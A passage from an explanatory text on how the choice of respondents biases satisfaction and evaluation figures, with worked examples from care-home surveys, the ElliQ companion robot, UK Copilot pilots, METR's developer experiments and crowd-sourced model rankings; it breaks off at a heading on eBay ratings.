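Clinicians may have been less willing to approach patients whom they were treating under compulsion, and the Norwegian data allow a rough check on how much this would matter. About 14% of the respondents were under a community treatment order, which obliges a person to accept treatment while living outside hospital. After adjustment for other differences, their satisfaction was 2.2 points lower on a scale from 8 to 32. Even if such patients should have made up 28% of the sample, including the missing ones would have lowered the average score by only about 0.3 points. Leaving out one dissatisfied group changes the average little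 if the group is small and the difference is modest. If clinicians avoided unhappy patients of every kind, the effect could have been much larger.

Care homes can also get high scores when staff do not pick the respondents. AIHW, an Australian government statistics agency, combined two years of surveys that the aged care regulator carried out while auditing 2,070 homes. The regulator randomly selected 10% of residents in each home. Of those who answered, 98% said they felt safe always or most of the time. The lowest result was 80%, for whether staff explained things to them. A satisfaction rate above 90% may therefore reflect good care, or dependent people's reluctance to criticise, which also inflates scores, and is not in itself a sign that staff chose the respondents.

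### When someone else answers for the resident

Excluding residents who can't answer a questionnaire would leave out most of the people in many homes. *Conducting research in care homes and reliability of data reported by proxy* (Towers, 2021) combined two English studies with 475 residents. The share who could answer for themselves ranged from 22% to 32% across the aspects of quality of life covered, with dignity the lowest and accommodation the highest. Only 31% lacked the capacity to consent, so a large group could agree to take part but could not get through the structured questions. Towers notes that many of them gave partial information.

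The usual solution is a proxy, a person who answers on the resident's behalf, but the result depends on who the proxy is. In Towers's data, the researchers rated every resident by combining what the resident said, their own observations, and interviews with staff and relatives. Staff tended to rate residents' quality of life higher than the researchers did, and families tended to rate it lower. On residents' social lives, the staff rating differed from the researchers' rating for 59% of residents. When residents could answer for themselves, their answers differed from the researchers' ratings in at most 11% of cases.

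This does not quite prove that the staff were wrong, because the researchers had based their ratings partly on the residents' own answers, so some of that agreement was built in. But it shows that staff ratings can't simply replace residents' answers. Staff ratings are also by far the easiest to collect. Staff answered more than 90% of the questions put to them, while the researchers managed to interview relatives for only a tenth of the residents.

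In a large survey of English care homes, staff systematically rated the quality of life of residents with dementia higher than the same residents' relatives did. To find out why, Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2019) interviewed 12 staff members and 12 relatives about their ratings in *Why do staff and family think differently about quality of life*. Many of the staff treated quality of life as the same thing as quality of care, so a low rating would have been a judgement on their own work. One nurse said she wanted to believe every resident had an excellent life, because otherwise she would wonder whether she was doing something wrong.

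Relatives used a different standard, comparing the resident with the person they had known before the illness. Some could not give a high rating to any life in a care home. Robertson and colleagues suggest that better care might never improve these relatives' ratings. A family's low rating therefore doesn't correct the staff's high one.

Changing who acts as proxy can change a published figure even if the care stays the same. Suppose proxies answer for 30% of a home's residents, and staff would describe 85% of those residents as having a good life, while relatives would describe 60% that way. Switching from staff to relatives would lower the home's overall figure by 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 percentage points. In AIHW's analysis, proxies gave less positive answers than residents did, so adding proxies does not always raise a home's figure. The best safeguard is to publish residents' own answers separately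 from those of proxies, and to state whether the proxies were staff or family.

### Australia's Residents' Experience Survey

Since 2022 the Australian government has run an annual survey that takes most of these choices away from staff. Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Residents’ Experience Survey* (2026), a guide for the companies that run care homes, sets out the procedure:

1. An independent survey team contacts the home at least four weeks ahead to arrange a visit. It sends posters and brochures, and checks which residents will need an interpreter or other help.
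2. On the morning of the visit, the team collects an up-to-date list of residents and a map of the building. A member of staff tells the team which residents are not eligible.
3. A digital tool produces a random sequence of rooms, and the interviewers follow it until they have enough interviews. They need at least 20% of residents, and more in small homes. A home with 50 residents has a target of 13, and a home with fewer than 12 must have everyone invited.
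4. The tool draws 40% of the sample from residents with what the guide calls diverse backgrounds, where the team can identify them, and 60% from the others.
5. The interviewers approach each resident directly, ask for consent and hold the interview in private. Staff must stay away, and the team does not tell them whom it invited or who took part. A resident may have a relative or another trusted person present.
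6. If the team misses its target, it comes back for a second visit. The home cannot withdraw once the interviews are complete.

The guide also leaves it to trained interviewers to judge whether a resident can take part meaningfully. Dementia is not a reason for exclusion, and interviewers can use pictures of smiling and frowning faces or come back later in the day. If the resident can't answer, the team may turn to a proxy, but only to a formally appointed decision-maker on a government register. The team does not ask the home for that person's details, so the home can't suggest a relative who is likely to praise it.

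The 40/60 split is a form of stratified sampling, which means dividing the list into groups and drawing a set number at random from each. It guarantees that the sample includes people whom a simple random draw of 13 might miss. It also gives residents unequal chances of selection. In a home where a fifth of residents have a diverse background, each of those residents is more than two and a half times as likely to be drawn as anyone else.

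If 70% of these residents and 90% of the others are satisfied, the true rate for the home is 86%, but the expected rate in the sample is 82%, so selection makes the home look worse than it is. Selection could also make a home look better than it is. The guide's definition includes people with a disability and people who live in rural areas, so in some homes it may cover most of the residents, and a 40% share would then be too small. Weighting each group to its true share of the home would remove the error in both cases.

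Homes can still influence the result, and they have a reason to try. The survey accounts for 33% of a home's overall star rating, more than any other component. Four openings remain:

| Opening | How it could change the result | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff advise on who is ineligible, and on whose behaviour might affect an interview | Staff could steer the team away from unhappy residents | Checking exclusions against the home's records and publishing their number |
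| The home has four weeks' notice | Staff can't know whom the tool will pick, but they can improve meals and staffing before the visit | A shorter notice period, though the team also uses this time to book interpreters |
| Residents in active palliative care are excluded | The result doesn't cover care at the end of life | Stating the exclusion beside the figure, or asking their families separately |
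| A home may decline to take part | National results look too good if worse homes decline | Publishing which homes declined |

Excluding residents in active palliative care probably has little effect in most homes. If three of 50 residents are excluded and their satisfaction is 30 points lower than everyone else's, the overall figure rises by less than 2 points. Advice from staff could bias the results more, because the survey team relies on it to apply the eligibility rules. It is also hard to keep participation secret in a small home, where staff can see which doors the interviewers knock on.

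In a single home, chance can distort the result more than biased selection does. With 13 interviews among 50 residents and a true satisfaction rate of 78%, chance can move the result by about 20 points in either direction, compared with the 12 points of bias in the example of the 15 excluded residents. Across hundreds of homes, chance errors largely cancel out, but a habit of excluding unhappy residents raises every home's figure. The random draw therefore makes the survey more reliable for estimating national satisfaction than for comparing two neighbouring homes.

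Hospitals have an advantage over care homes here because most of their patients leave. HCAHPS, the US government's standard survey of hospital patients, uses a random sample of recently discharged adults. Surveyors contact them between two days and six weeks after they leave, so nurses don't choose the respondents or sit with them while they answer. Eligibility depends mainly on recorded facts, such as the patient's age and where they went after discharge. If a patient went home, staff can't exclude them merely for seeming confused or angry.

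These rules still leave out some of the frailest people, including those discharged to a nursing home or hospice. Until 2025 the rules also required patients to answer for themselves, but a proxy can now answer for them. HCAHPS avoids most of the gatekeeper problem, but many patients who receive the survey at home never reply.

### The ElliQ companion robot in New York

The widely repeated figure of a reported 95% reduction in loneliness among users of ElliQ, an AI companion, also comes from people whom staff selected. ElliQ is a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics that chats with older people, starts conversations, plays games and reminds them to take their medicine. In 2022 the New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) began giving the robots free to isolated older people. It announced the results in NYSOFA and Intuition Robotics' *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion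 Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023).

The 95% figure has been reported in at least three ways. The announcement's title refers to a 95% reduction in loneliness. *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023) cites Greg Olsen, the head of NYSOFA, as saying that 95% of users reported a reduction. The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) quotes a NYSOFA report in which 95% of users call the robots "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being".

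These are very different claims. If 95 out of 100 users each went from 8 to 7 on a ten-point loneliness scale, 95% of users would have improved, but average loneliness would have fallen by only about 12%. The versions that count users are much more plausible, since a 95% reduction in loneliness itself would mean it had almost disappeared.

Reports also differ on how many people the figure covers. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly* described the state's report as based on the 800 users in the pilot. But Fry found that by late September 2023, almost two months after the announcement, only a little over 300 people had received a robot, out of 834 planned. The actual sample was 107 older adults who had had the robot for at least 30 days, according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues,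 2024). If 95% of them answered favourably, that is about 102 people.

Several conditions limited who could give those 107 answers. People generally have to want a robot, although a neighbour or case manager may suggest one. ElliQ's website puts New York applicants on a waiting list until someone from the local office for the aging contacts them. Hoodline (2026), citing a state flyer, reported that the robot also needs a stable internet connection and speaks only English in the state programme.

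Local staff then decide who is suitable. In WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors, but ElliQ isn’t one-size-fits-all*, Mary Reedy of the Dutchess County office described an assessment that rules out people with Alzheimer's or other forms of dementia. If the applicant has a caregiver, the caregiver also says whether they think the robot would be a good match.

The assessment includes questions about loneliness, such as how often the applicant feels that nobody really knows them well. This makes sense for a programme meant to help lonely people, but it makes claims about improvement harder to support. Loneliness rises and falls, and people who join at a bad time will on average feel somewhat better a few months later, even without a robot. The woman at the centre of Fry's article lost her husband about six months before ElliQ arrived. She credits the robot with helping her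 through her grief, and she may well be right, but a survey without a comparison group can't separate the robot's effect from the passage of time.

The 30-day rule also excludes anyone who sent the robot back in the first few weeks. Broadbent and colleagues write that some users were surprised or annoyed by how often ElliQ started a conversation, and these people seem the most likely to have given up early. The robot itself presented the company's questionnaire, so users who had unplugged it couldn't be asked, and users who had grown fond of it may not have wanted to give it a bad review.

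If about 300 people had a robot at the time of the survey, the 102 favourable answers show only that between 34% and 98% of all recipients found it helpful. The lower figure is too low because it counts everyone outside the sample as dissatisfied, including people whose robot had only just arrived. But the 95% alone doesn't show where in this range the true figure lies.

A somewhat larger survey gave a lower figure. Broadbent and colleagues, who include the chief executive of Intuition Robotics, report that 173 of 278 users in several programmes completed the company's questionnaire, and that 80% of them felt less lonely with the robot. This group included some of New York's 107 users. Respondents had used their robots on more days than non-respondents, and Broadbent and colleagues recommend following up the non-respondents to see whether their experience differed.

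Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* describes the people the company approached as a "randomized group" of users who had all had ElliQ for at least 30 days, which is another random draw from a filtered list. The company's first survey, reported in its *2022 ElliQ Impact Report*, had an even weaker basis because its 40 respondents chose to take part. None of them disagreed that the robot helped with loneliness.

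New York still had reason to screen people. A person with dementia might believe the robot is alive, or become distressed when it speaks. Dor Skuler, the chief executive of Intuition Robotics, told WAMC that ElliQ keeps reminding users that it is a machine, but this safeguard works only if users understand and remember the reminder. Skuler also said he would rather have fewer robots in use than have them reach the wrong people.

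Stricter screening may even be justified. Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at a New York research institute, told WAMC that giving a non-human companion to an extremely lonely person could harm their social life. One user in the same report had skipped her bingo night to stay home with ElliQ. It would be unethical to give the robot to people it might harm just to get a more representative sample.

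Stated carefully, the state's result is that about 95% of 107 older New Yorkers whom local staff had judged suitable for the robot, and who had kept it for at least 30 days, found it helpful against loneliness. If local offices keep screening people the same way, this gives some idea of what future recipients who keep the robot will say about it. The result can't be generalized to all older New Yorkers or to people with dementia, and it doesn't measure how much the robot reduces loneliness.

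Answering that last question requires a comparison group. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of a different AI care robot, with 30 older people living alone in the robot group and 30 in a control group. Loneliness and depression improved significantly in the robot group relative to the controls. This supports the idea that such robots can help, but the reductions in another robot study covered by the review were not statistically significant.

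NYSOFA has kept using its original figure as the programme has grown. In 2026, CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely* reported that the state had placed 900 robots and had about 300 people waiting, and repeated the 95% reduction in loneliness. The local offices could make the figure much more informative, without changing who gets a robot, by publishing how many applicants they turned down and why, how many recipients returned the robot within 30 days, and how many of the rest they surveyed.

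## Recruiting users for a pilot or trial of an AI system

A pilot of a new AI system has no users until someone recruits them. If an organisation has 1,000 licences for an AI assistant, its choice of which employees get one can bias the satisfaction rate before anyone answers a survey question.

The organisation can ask for volunteers, let managers or colleagues nominate people, or select employees at random. Researchers without a workforce to recruit from often use a panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take part in studies, and choose members so that the sample matches the population in age and other characteristics.

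People who volunteer for a pilot are usually keener on AI than their colleagues. Suppose 30% of a company's employees are keen on AI, and 90% of them would be satisfied with an assistant, compared with 60% of everyone else. If every employee had a licence, 69% would be satisfied, but in a pilot where 80% of the users are keen, 84% would be. The pilot figure is a fair guide if the company plans to give licences only to people who ask for them, but it overstates satisfaction by 15 points if the company plans to give everyone a licence.

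Nomination probably has a similar effect, since a manager is likely to think first of people who will make good use of the tool, much as local offices in New York judged who was suitable for an ElliQ robot. A random draw avoids both problems when the tool is handed out, but people can still ignore the tool or the survey about it. A matched panel resembles the population only in the characteristics the researchers matched.

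### The Copilot pilot at the Department for Business and Trade

The UK's Department for Business and Trade included both volunteers and randomly selected staff in its pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes how the department allocated 1,000 licences for the last three months of 2024. Staff based in the UK could volunteer until about 70% of the licences had gone. The department gave the remaining 30% or so to a random sample, stratified by grade and directorate group.

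In November, the department asked all licence holders, including those who had not used Copilot, to keep a diary for a week, recording each task they used it for, and to say how satisfied they were overall. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Only 18% of these (about 54) came from people who had been given licences at random.

Approximately 246 of 700 volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with 54 of 300 random recipients, so volunteers were about twice as likely to return one. The department had also required volunteers, but not random recipients, to agree to take part in the evaluation before they got a licence.

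The department reported that 72% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot. Fewer than 1% were dissatisfied and about 8% were neutral, but about 19% left the question blank. The department kept the blanks in the total, which lowers the satisfaction rate. Of the 244 people who answered, 88% were satisfied. The department excluded blanks from its other main measure, a score based on whether people would recommend Copilot to a colleague, so the two results cover different groups.

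### What a non-significant difference can show

The department checked whether its respondents resembled its staff. Volunteers were over-represented by far more than chance could explain, but their satisfaction did not differ significantly from that of recipients chosen at random. The department therefore decided that it could treat the respondents as representative without weighting the results, although it warned that respondents might differ from other staff in ways it could not identify.

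With groups of this size, a test can easily miss a real difference. If the satisfaction rate is about 72% in both groups, the standard error of the difference between them is:

**√(0.72 × 0.28 × (1/54 + 1/246)) ≈ 0.067**

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the true satisfaction rate were ten points higher among volunteers, a comparison of percentages with samples this size would produce a significant result only about one time in three. The department's test used the full range of answers, from very dissatisfied to very satisfied, so it may have been somewhat more sensitive. But it had fewer people to compare because some left answers blank.

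A 13-point difference would matter a great deal for a decision about the whole department. With that difference, an overall rate of 72% would mean that about 74% of volunteers and 61% of random recipients were satisfied. Weighting the random recipients to match their 30% share of licences would lower the overall rate only to about 70%, because most licences went to volunteers. But the random recipients resemble the rest of the staff, so a better forecast for a rollout to everyone would be closer to 61%. The department should therefore have published the satisfaction rate for random recipients separately, with its margin of error, whether or not the difference was significant.

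Even that rate would have been uncertain, because the random recipients chose whether to reply. Someone who never asked for Copilot and never opened it has little reason to fill in a diary about it. Microsoft's usage data show that about a third of licence holders did not use Copilot in the main diary week. Some of them will have used it in other weeks, but only two of the 300 respondents answered the satisfaction question by saying that they had not used it. If 39 of the 54 random recipients who replied were satisfied (72%), the true rate among all 300 random recipients could be between 13% and 95%.

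Measuring the difference between the two groups to within five points would have taken about 620 diaries from each. At an 18% response rate, the department would have had to give out about 3,400 licences at random. Following up the people who did not reply would have been much cheaper. Someone who won't complete the diary's three spreadsheets may still answer a single question about satisfaction. If 240 of the 300 random recipients had answered that question, the margin of error on their satisfaction rate would have been about 6 points, and nonresponse could have biased the rate far less.

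The department also ran a small timed test with six Copilot users and five people without Copilot. It chose the users from staff who had returned diaries, and the others from colleagues the diary writers had said did a similar job. Copilot users took about 13 minutes on average to summarise reports, and the others took 42, but Copilot users were slower at analysing data in Excel. The department divided the 11 people among four kinds of task, so one unusually fast or slow person could change a result considerably. It acknowledged that differences in skill might explain some of the results.

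### Two larger Copilot evaluations

The same department took part in a much bigger trial, which gave licences to 20,000 employees of 12 public organisations and is covered by the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Another participant, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), later published its own evaluation, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). Because the trials overlapped, their results are not three independent confirmations that staff like Copilot.

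| Evaluation | How people got a licence | Survey or diary responses | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Business and Trade | About 70% volunteered, and the department drew about 30% at random | 300 (32%) | 72% satisfied, or 88% of those who answered the question |
| Government Digital Service | Organisations received licences broadly in line with their staff numbers | 7,115 (about 36%) | Average score of 7.7 out of 10 |
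| Department for Work and Pensions | Staff volunteered or colleagues nominated them, first come, first served | 1,716 (48%) | 95% very or somewhat satisfied |

The 23-point gap between the two departments' satisfaction rates shrinks to seven points when blank answers are left out of the lower figure. DWP did not recruit at random, which could explain the remaining gap, but so could the wording of the questions or differences in the work people do.

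In the cross-government trial, the organisers tried to match the number of licences to each organisation's workforce. But each organisation had to take at least 1,000, and these minimums accounted for 12,000 of the 20,000 licences, so the match could only be loose. Matching by workforce size also did nothing to make the users typical of the staff within each organisation.

The cross-government survey gives clearer evidence of who did not respond. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while usage data show that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. These measures differ, since a person can try a tool once and then stop, but inactive users were probably much less likely to respond. Respondents estimated that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day on average. If the inactive 20% saved no time, and active users who did not respond saved as much as those who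 did, the average for all licence holders would be about 21 minutes. This correction adjusts only for who responded, because without a comparison group it cannot account for errors in people's estimates of their savings.

DWP did survey a comparison group, a random sample of staff without licences chosen to resemble the Copilot users in grade and business area. It invited 9,300 people and received 2,535 replies. It then used regression, a statistical method, to adjust for differences between the two groups in several other characteristics.

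Staff with and without a licence were fairly similar in the characteristics found in staff records, but not in enthusiasm. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a very strong one), having a licence had an association of 0.11 with grade, 0.34 with previous experience with AI, and 0.48 with initial interest in Copilot. Matching on grade and business area therefore did little to reduce the difference in enthusiasm, which was the difference most likely to bias the results.

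Adjusting for enthusiasm changed two of the three main results, in opposite directions:

| Estimated effect of having Copilot | No adjustment | Adjusted for job, grade, age, gender and health | Also adjusted for interest in AI | Also adjusted for experience with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved (minutes) | 10 | 11 | 19 | 19 |
| Job satisfaction (points on a 7-point scale) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
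| Satisfaction with own work quality (points on a 7-point scale) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

To explain the time result, DWP suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on routine tasks anyway, for instance because they like to refine their emails. A simple comparison with less keen colleagues would then understate the time saved. Enthusiasts were probably also happier at work already, which would explain why the simple comparison overstated Copilot's effect on job satisfaction. Recruiting volunteers and nominees can therefore make a tool look worse on one measure and better on another.

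The figure of 19 minutes may not be closer to the truth than 11. DWP asked users about their initial interest in Copilot only after they had started using it, and those who came to like it may remember having been keener than they were. If so, the adjustment removes part of Copilot's effect along with the effect of selection.

The 19 minutes a day that DWP reports as the time saved across eight tasks is actually the average of eight separate estimates, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. The estimates add up to more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when about 70% of users put their own total saving at an hour or less. Some of the difference between the groups probably reflects the people or the way they answered. The 19-minute figure also can't be compared directly with the 26 minutes from the cross-government survey.

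A lottery among applicants would have been a better safeguard. If 6,000 people apply for 3,500 licences and the department draws the winners at random, those who miss out are, on average, as keen as those who win, so the department doesn't have to measure enthusiasm. It would still need good response rates in both groups, and a survey before the trial would help it check for differences between them. The result would apply only to people who want Copilot, so a department considering a wider rollout would also need to give licences to some randomly chosen people who had not applied.

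### An experiment that enthusiasts avoided

Copilot pilots gave participants the tool, which attracted people who wanted it. An experiment that takes a tool away can deter people who want to use it. METR, a US non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, encountered this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers.

In its first experiment, in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR (2026) described a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers worked on their own open-source projects and described each task to METR before starting it. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for that task. The developers recorded how long each task took, and the data cover more than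 800 tasks.

This time, the ten returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have shown it were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

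Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long by hand. AI would cut the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30, an average saving of 21.5%. If the developer keeps 20 of those 30 tasks out of the trial, the average saving on the 80 submitted tasks is only about 12%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for those 80, but they no longer represent the developer's work as a whole.

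Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI for them, and one finished none of these tasks. This problem is more serious because it happens after random assignment, so the completed tasks in the two groups may no longer be comparable. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

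METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. It thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason for this reluctance, but it did not compare the two pay rates experimentally. It also notes that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the speed-up was larger than the estimates suggest, but it can't show how much larger. Another problem, which did not involve selection, was that some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

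METR listed six other ways to study the question. The table combines the drawbacks it has described with others that follow from the designs.

| Option | What it would improve | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More developers might agree to work without AI | Each hour of data may cost more, and a short burst of work may not be typical |
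| Fixed tasks set by the researchers | Developers can't hold back tasks | The tasks may not resemble the developers' own work |
| Random assignment of whole developers, so that each always or never uses AI | Reduces the selection of tasks | Makes the selection of developers worse, and is less able to detect an effect |
| Records of developers' normal work | Include people who would refuse to work without AI | Developers choose when to use AI, so there is no fair comparison |
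| Questionnaires | Are cheap and can reach heavy users | People are poor at estimating how long work would have taken without AI |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | Don't depend on recruiting developers | Measure what agents can do, and not how much they help people |

Fixed tasks and short experiments seem the most promising ways to remove selection bias, since a developer who would refuse to give up AI for months might do so for a day. But the result would be about that day's tasks, so an organisation that wants to know how much AI speeds up its normal work would still need some evidence from that work.

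METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR asked about value separately because people may use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important.

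These respondents were a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could easily reach. Only about 2% of those contacted by email replied, while METR's own staff and contacts were far more likely to reply. METR warns of significant selection bias. People with a strong interest in AI may have been more willing to answer, which would push the estimates up, but METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of the increase in value of any group it examined. The employees may have been more cautious because they knew that developers in the first experiment had overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points.

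Working three times as fast means spending 67% less time on a task, far more than the 4% and 18% reductions in the experiment. The true figure for typical developers could lie between these results, since selection probably lowered the experimental estimates and may have raised the survey's. Measurement error also matters. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

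In November 2026, METR published a study of AI use at the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure came from informal polls and interviews. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

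### How the choice of raters changes a model comparison

Recruitment also matters when people compare several AI models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors talk to two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Anyone can take part, so the ranking reflects the preferences of people who choose to use the site. Developers can also distort such rankings by publishing only their best results, but who votes would matter even if every result were public.

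*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to recruit a broader group. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. In late 2023, the participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. The British and American participants roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and the researchers set quotas elsewhere so that no region dominated.

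The ranking changed with the participants' location. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement must be due to chance, because the regional groups were much smaller than the whole sample. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the results were so noisy that they barely distinguished the top ten models.

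They also compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena, using the same method to rank the models in both. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models did significantly better. But PRISM asked people to discuss their values and controversial subjects, while Chatbot Arena had more practical and coding questions. One open model, Zephyr, did well on controversial subjects but not when people could discuss anything they liked. So the gap between the two rankings can't be attributed to the raters alone.

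To isolate the effect of who chooses, Kirk and colleagues simulated a small group picking one model for everyone. They drew a group of participants, took the model it rated highest, and checked how the wider population had rated that model. The model chosen by 100 American men tended to suit Americans as a whole less well than one chosen by 100 people from the full US sample. A group of 100 white Americans tended to choose models with a slightly better average rating across the population, but worse ratings from people who were not white.

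Prolific has since run a much larger comparison, called HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They set targets for 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then said which was better.

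Petrova and colleagues weighted the results to match census data. Weighting can change which model wins. Suppose 60% of people under 35 prefer model A to model B, but only 40% of older people do. If 80% of the voters are under 35, A wins with 56% of the vote. If under-35s make up 30% of the adult population, weighting the same votes reduces A's share to 46%, and B wins.

Age made the most difference to model rankings in HUMAINE. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. A ranking based mostly on young users would have made it look like a better choice for older people than it was.

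Despite these shifts, the overall ranking isn't arbitrary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and it also led among older people in both countries. Many models further down had very similar scores, so a small change in preferences could move them several places. An organisation choosing between two such models for a particular group of users should look at that group's results and check whether the difference between the models is larger than chance would produce.

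The dataset has continued to grow, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a version with 174,000 votes on 33 models. Some groups still have few votes. When the researchers narrowed the data to 15 models, the largest ethnic group had 14,266 votes and the smallest had 1,392, or about 13 for each possible pair of models.

Weighting also can't make paid online participants fully typical of the population. A 60-year-old who regularly takes part in Prolific studies is probably more comfortable with technology than most people that age, and giving their vote more weight does not change this. HUMAINE did not weight by education or gender, and it covers only two countries. Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters, although it has released the data so others can check the results.

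Finding better raters may not be enough to evaluate safety. When Petrova and colleagues asked participants which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they asked for an overall winner. Most participants had asked the models for information or everyday advice, which gave the models few chances to behave dangerously. Even a representative group of users could miss a rare but serious harm for the same reason.

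## Estimating satisfaction from the users who choose to rate

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, so developers get a steady supply of ratings without recruiting anyone. Any user can press the buttons, but very few do, and those who do may be either more or less satisfied than everyone else.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, counted how often developers rated a coding assistant that Google built into its internal programming software. They randomly sampled 372 developers from those who had made more than ten requests over nine weeks in the spring of 2025. These developers rated something in about 120 of their 6,300 conversations, or 2%. They rated about 200 of their 36,000 turns (one message and its reply), or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attributed the low rate to people not wanting to interrupt their work.

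As the covariance formula shows, a low rating rate biases the estimate only if users' willingness to rate varies with their satisfaction, so the developer needs to know which users choose to rate.

### Satisfied hospital patients reply more often

Hospitals have the same problem with postal surveys. Perneger, Peytremann-Bridevaux and Combescure (2020), in *Patient satisfaction and survey response in 717 hospital surveys in Switzerland*, analysed surveys from 164 hospitals between 2011 and 2015. Independent survey companies mailed a survey, without reminders, to adults discharged in a given month. Of 350,972 patients, 166,014 (47%) replied, giving an average score of 9.15 out of 10.

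Hospitals with more satisfied patients also had higher response rates, with a correlation of 0.61. Hospital type explains part of this, since specialised clinics did well on both measures and university hospitals did badly on both. But the correlation was still above 0.5 among large general hospitals, among small ones and among specialised clinics. It disappeared only among the five university hospitals, which supplied 25 of the 717 surveys.

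Perneger and colleagues then estimated how likely patients were to reply at each level of satisfaction. They knew how many patients each hospital had invited, but nothing else about those who did not reply. If four respondents gave a score of 8 and patients with that score reply 40% of the time, the hospital invited about ten such patients. Adding up these numbers for every score gives an estimate of the hospital's total invitations, which can be compared with the true total. They looked for the response curve (the reply rate at each score) whose estimates came closest to the true totals across all 717 surveys.

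The best curve relating patients' satisfaction to their chance of replying was J-shaped. Patients with scores between 3 and 7 had about a 20% chance of replying, the most satisfied had about a 70% chance, and the least satisfied were slightly more likely to reply than those in the middle. According to this curve, every hospital's reported average was too high, and the worst hospitals' averages were the most inflated.

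Suppose, for example, that 70% of patients who would give a score of 10 reply, but only 20% of those who would give a 5 do.

| | Patients who would give a 10 | True average | Response rate | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better hospital | 90% | 9.5 | 65% | 9.8 |
| Worse hospital | 60% | 8.0 | 50% | 9.2 |

The worse hospital's score rises by 1.2 points and the better one's by only about 0.3, because the worse hospital has more unhappy patients who can go missing from the sample. The true gap of 1.5 points therefore appears as about 0.6. The ranking stays the same, and it was largely preserved in the Swiss data too, where the reported and corrected averages had a correlation of 0.98. Perneger and colleagues worry that the compressed scores could make the worst hospitals complacent.

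The curve is inferred on the assumption that patients everywhere respond in the same way, which the researchers could not check. It is consistent with earlier evidence they cited that patients who reply only after a reminder are less satisfied than those who reply at once. They also considered whether agreeable people might both give high scores and return questionnaires. That would change the explanation, but the average would still be too high.

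### Near-perfect ratings on eBay

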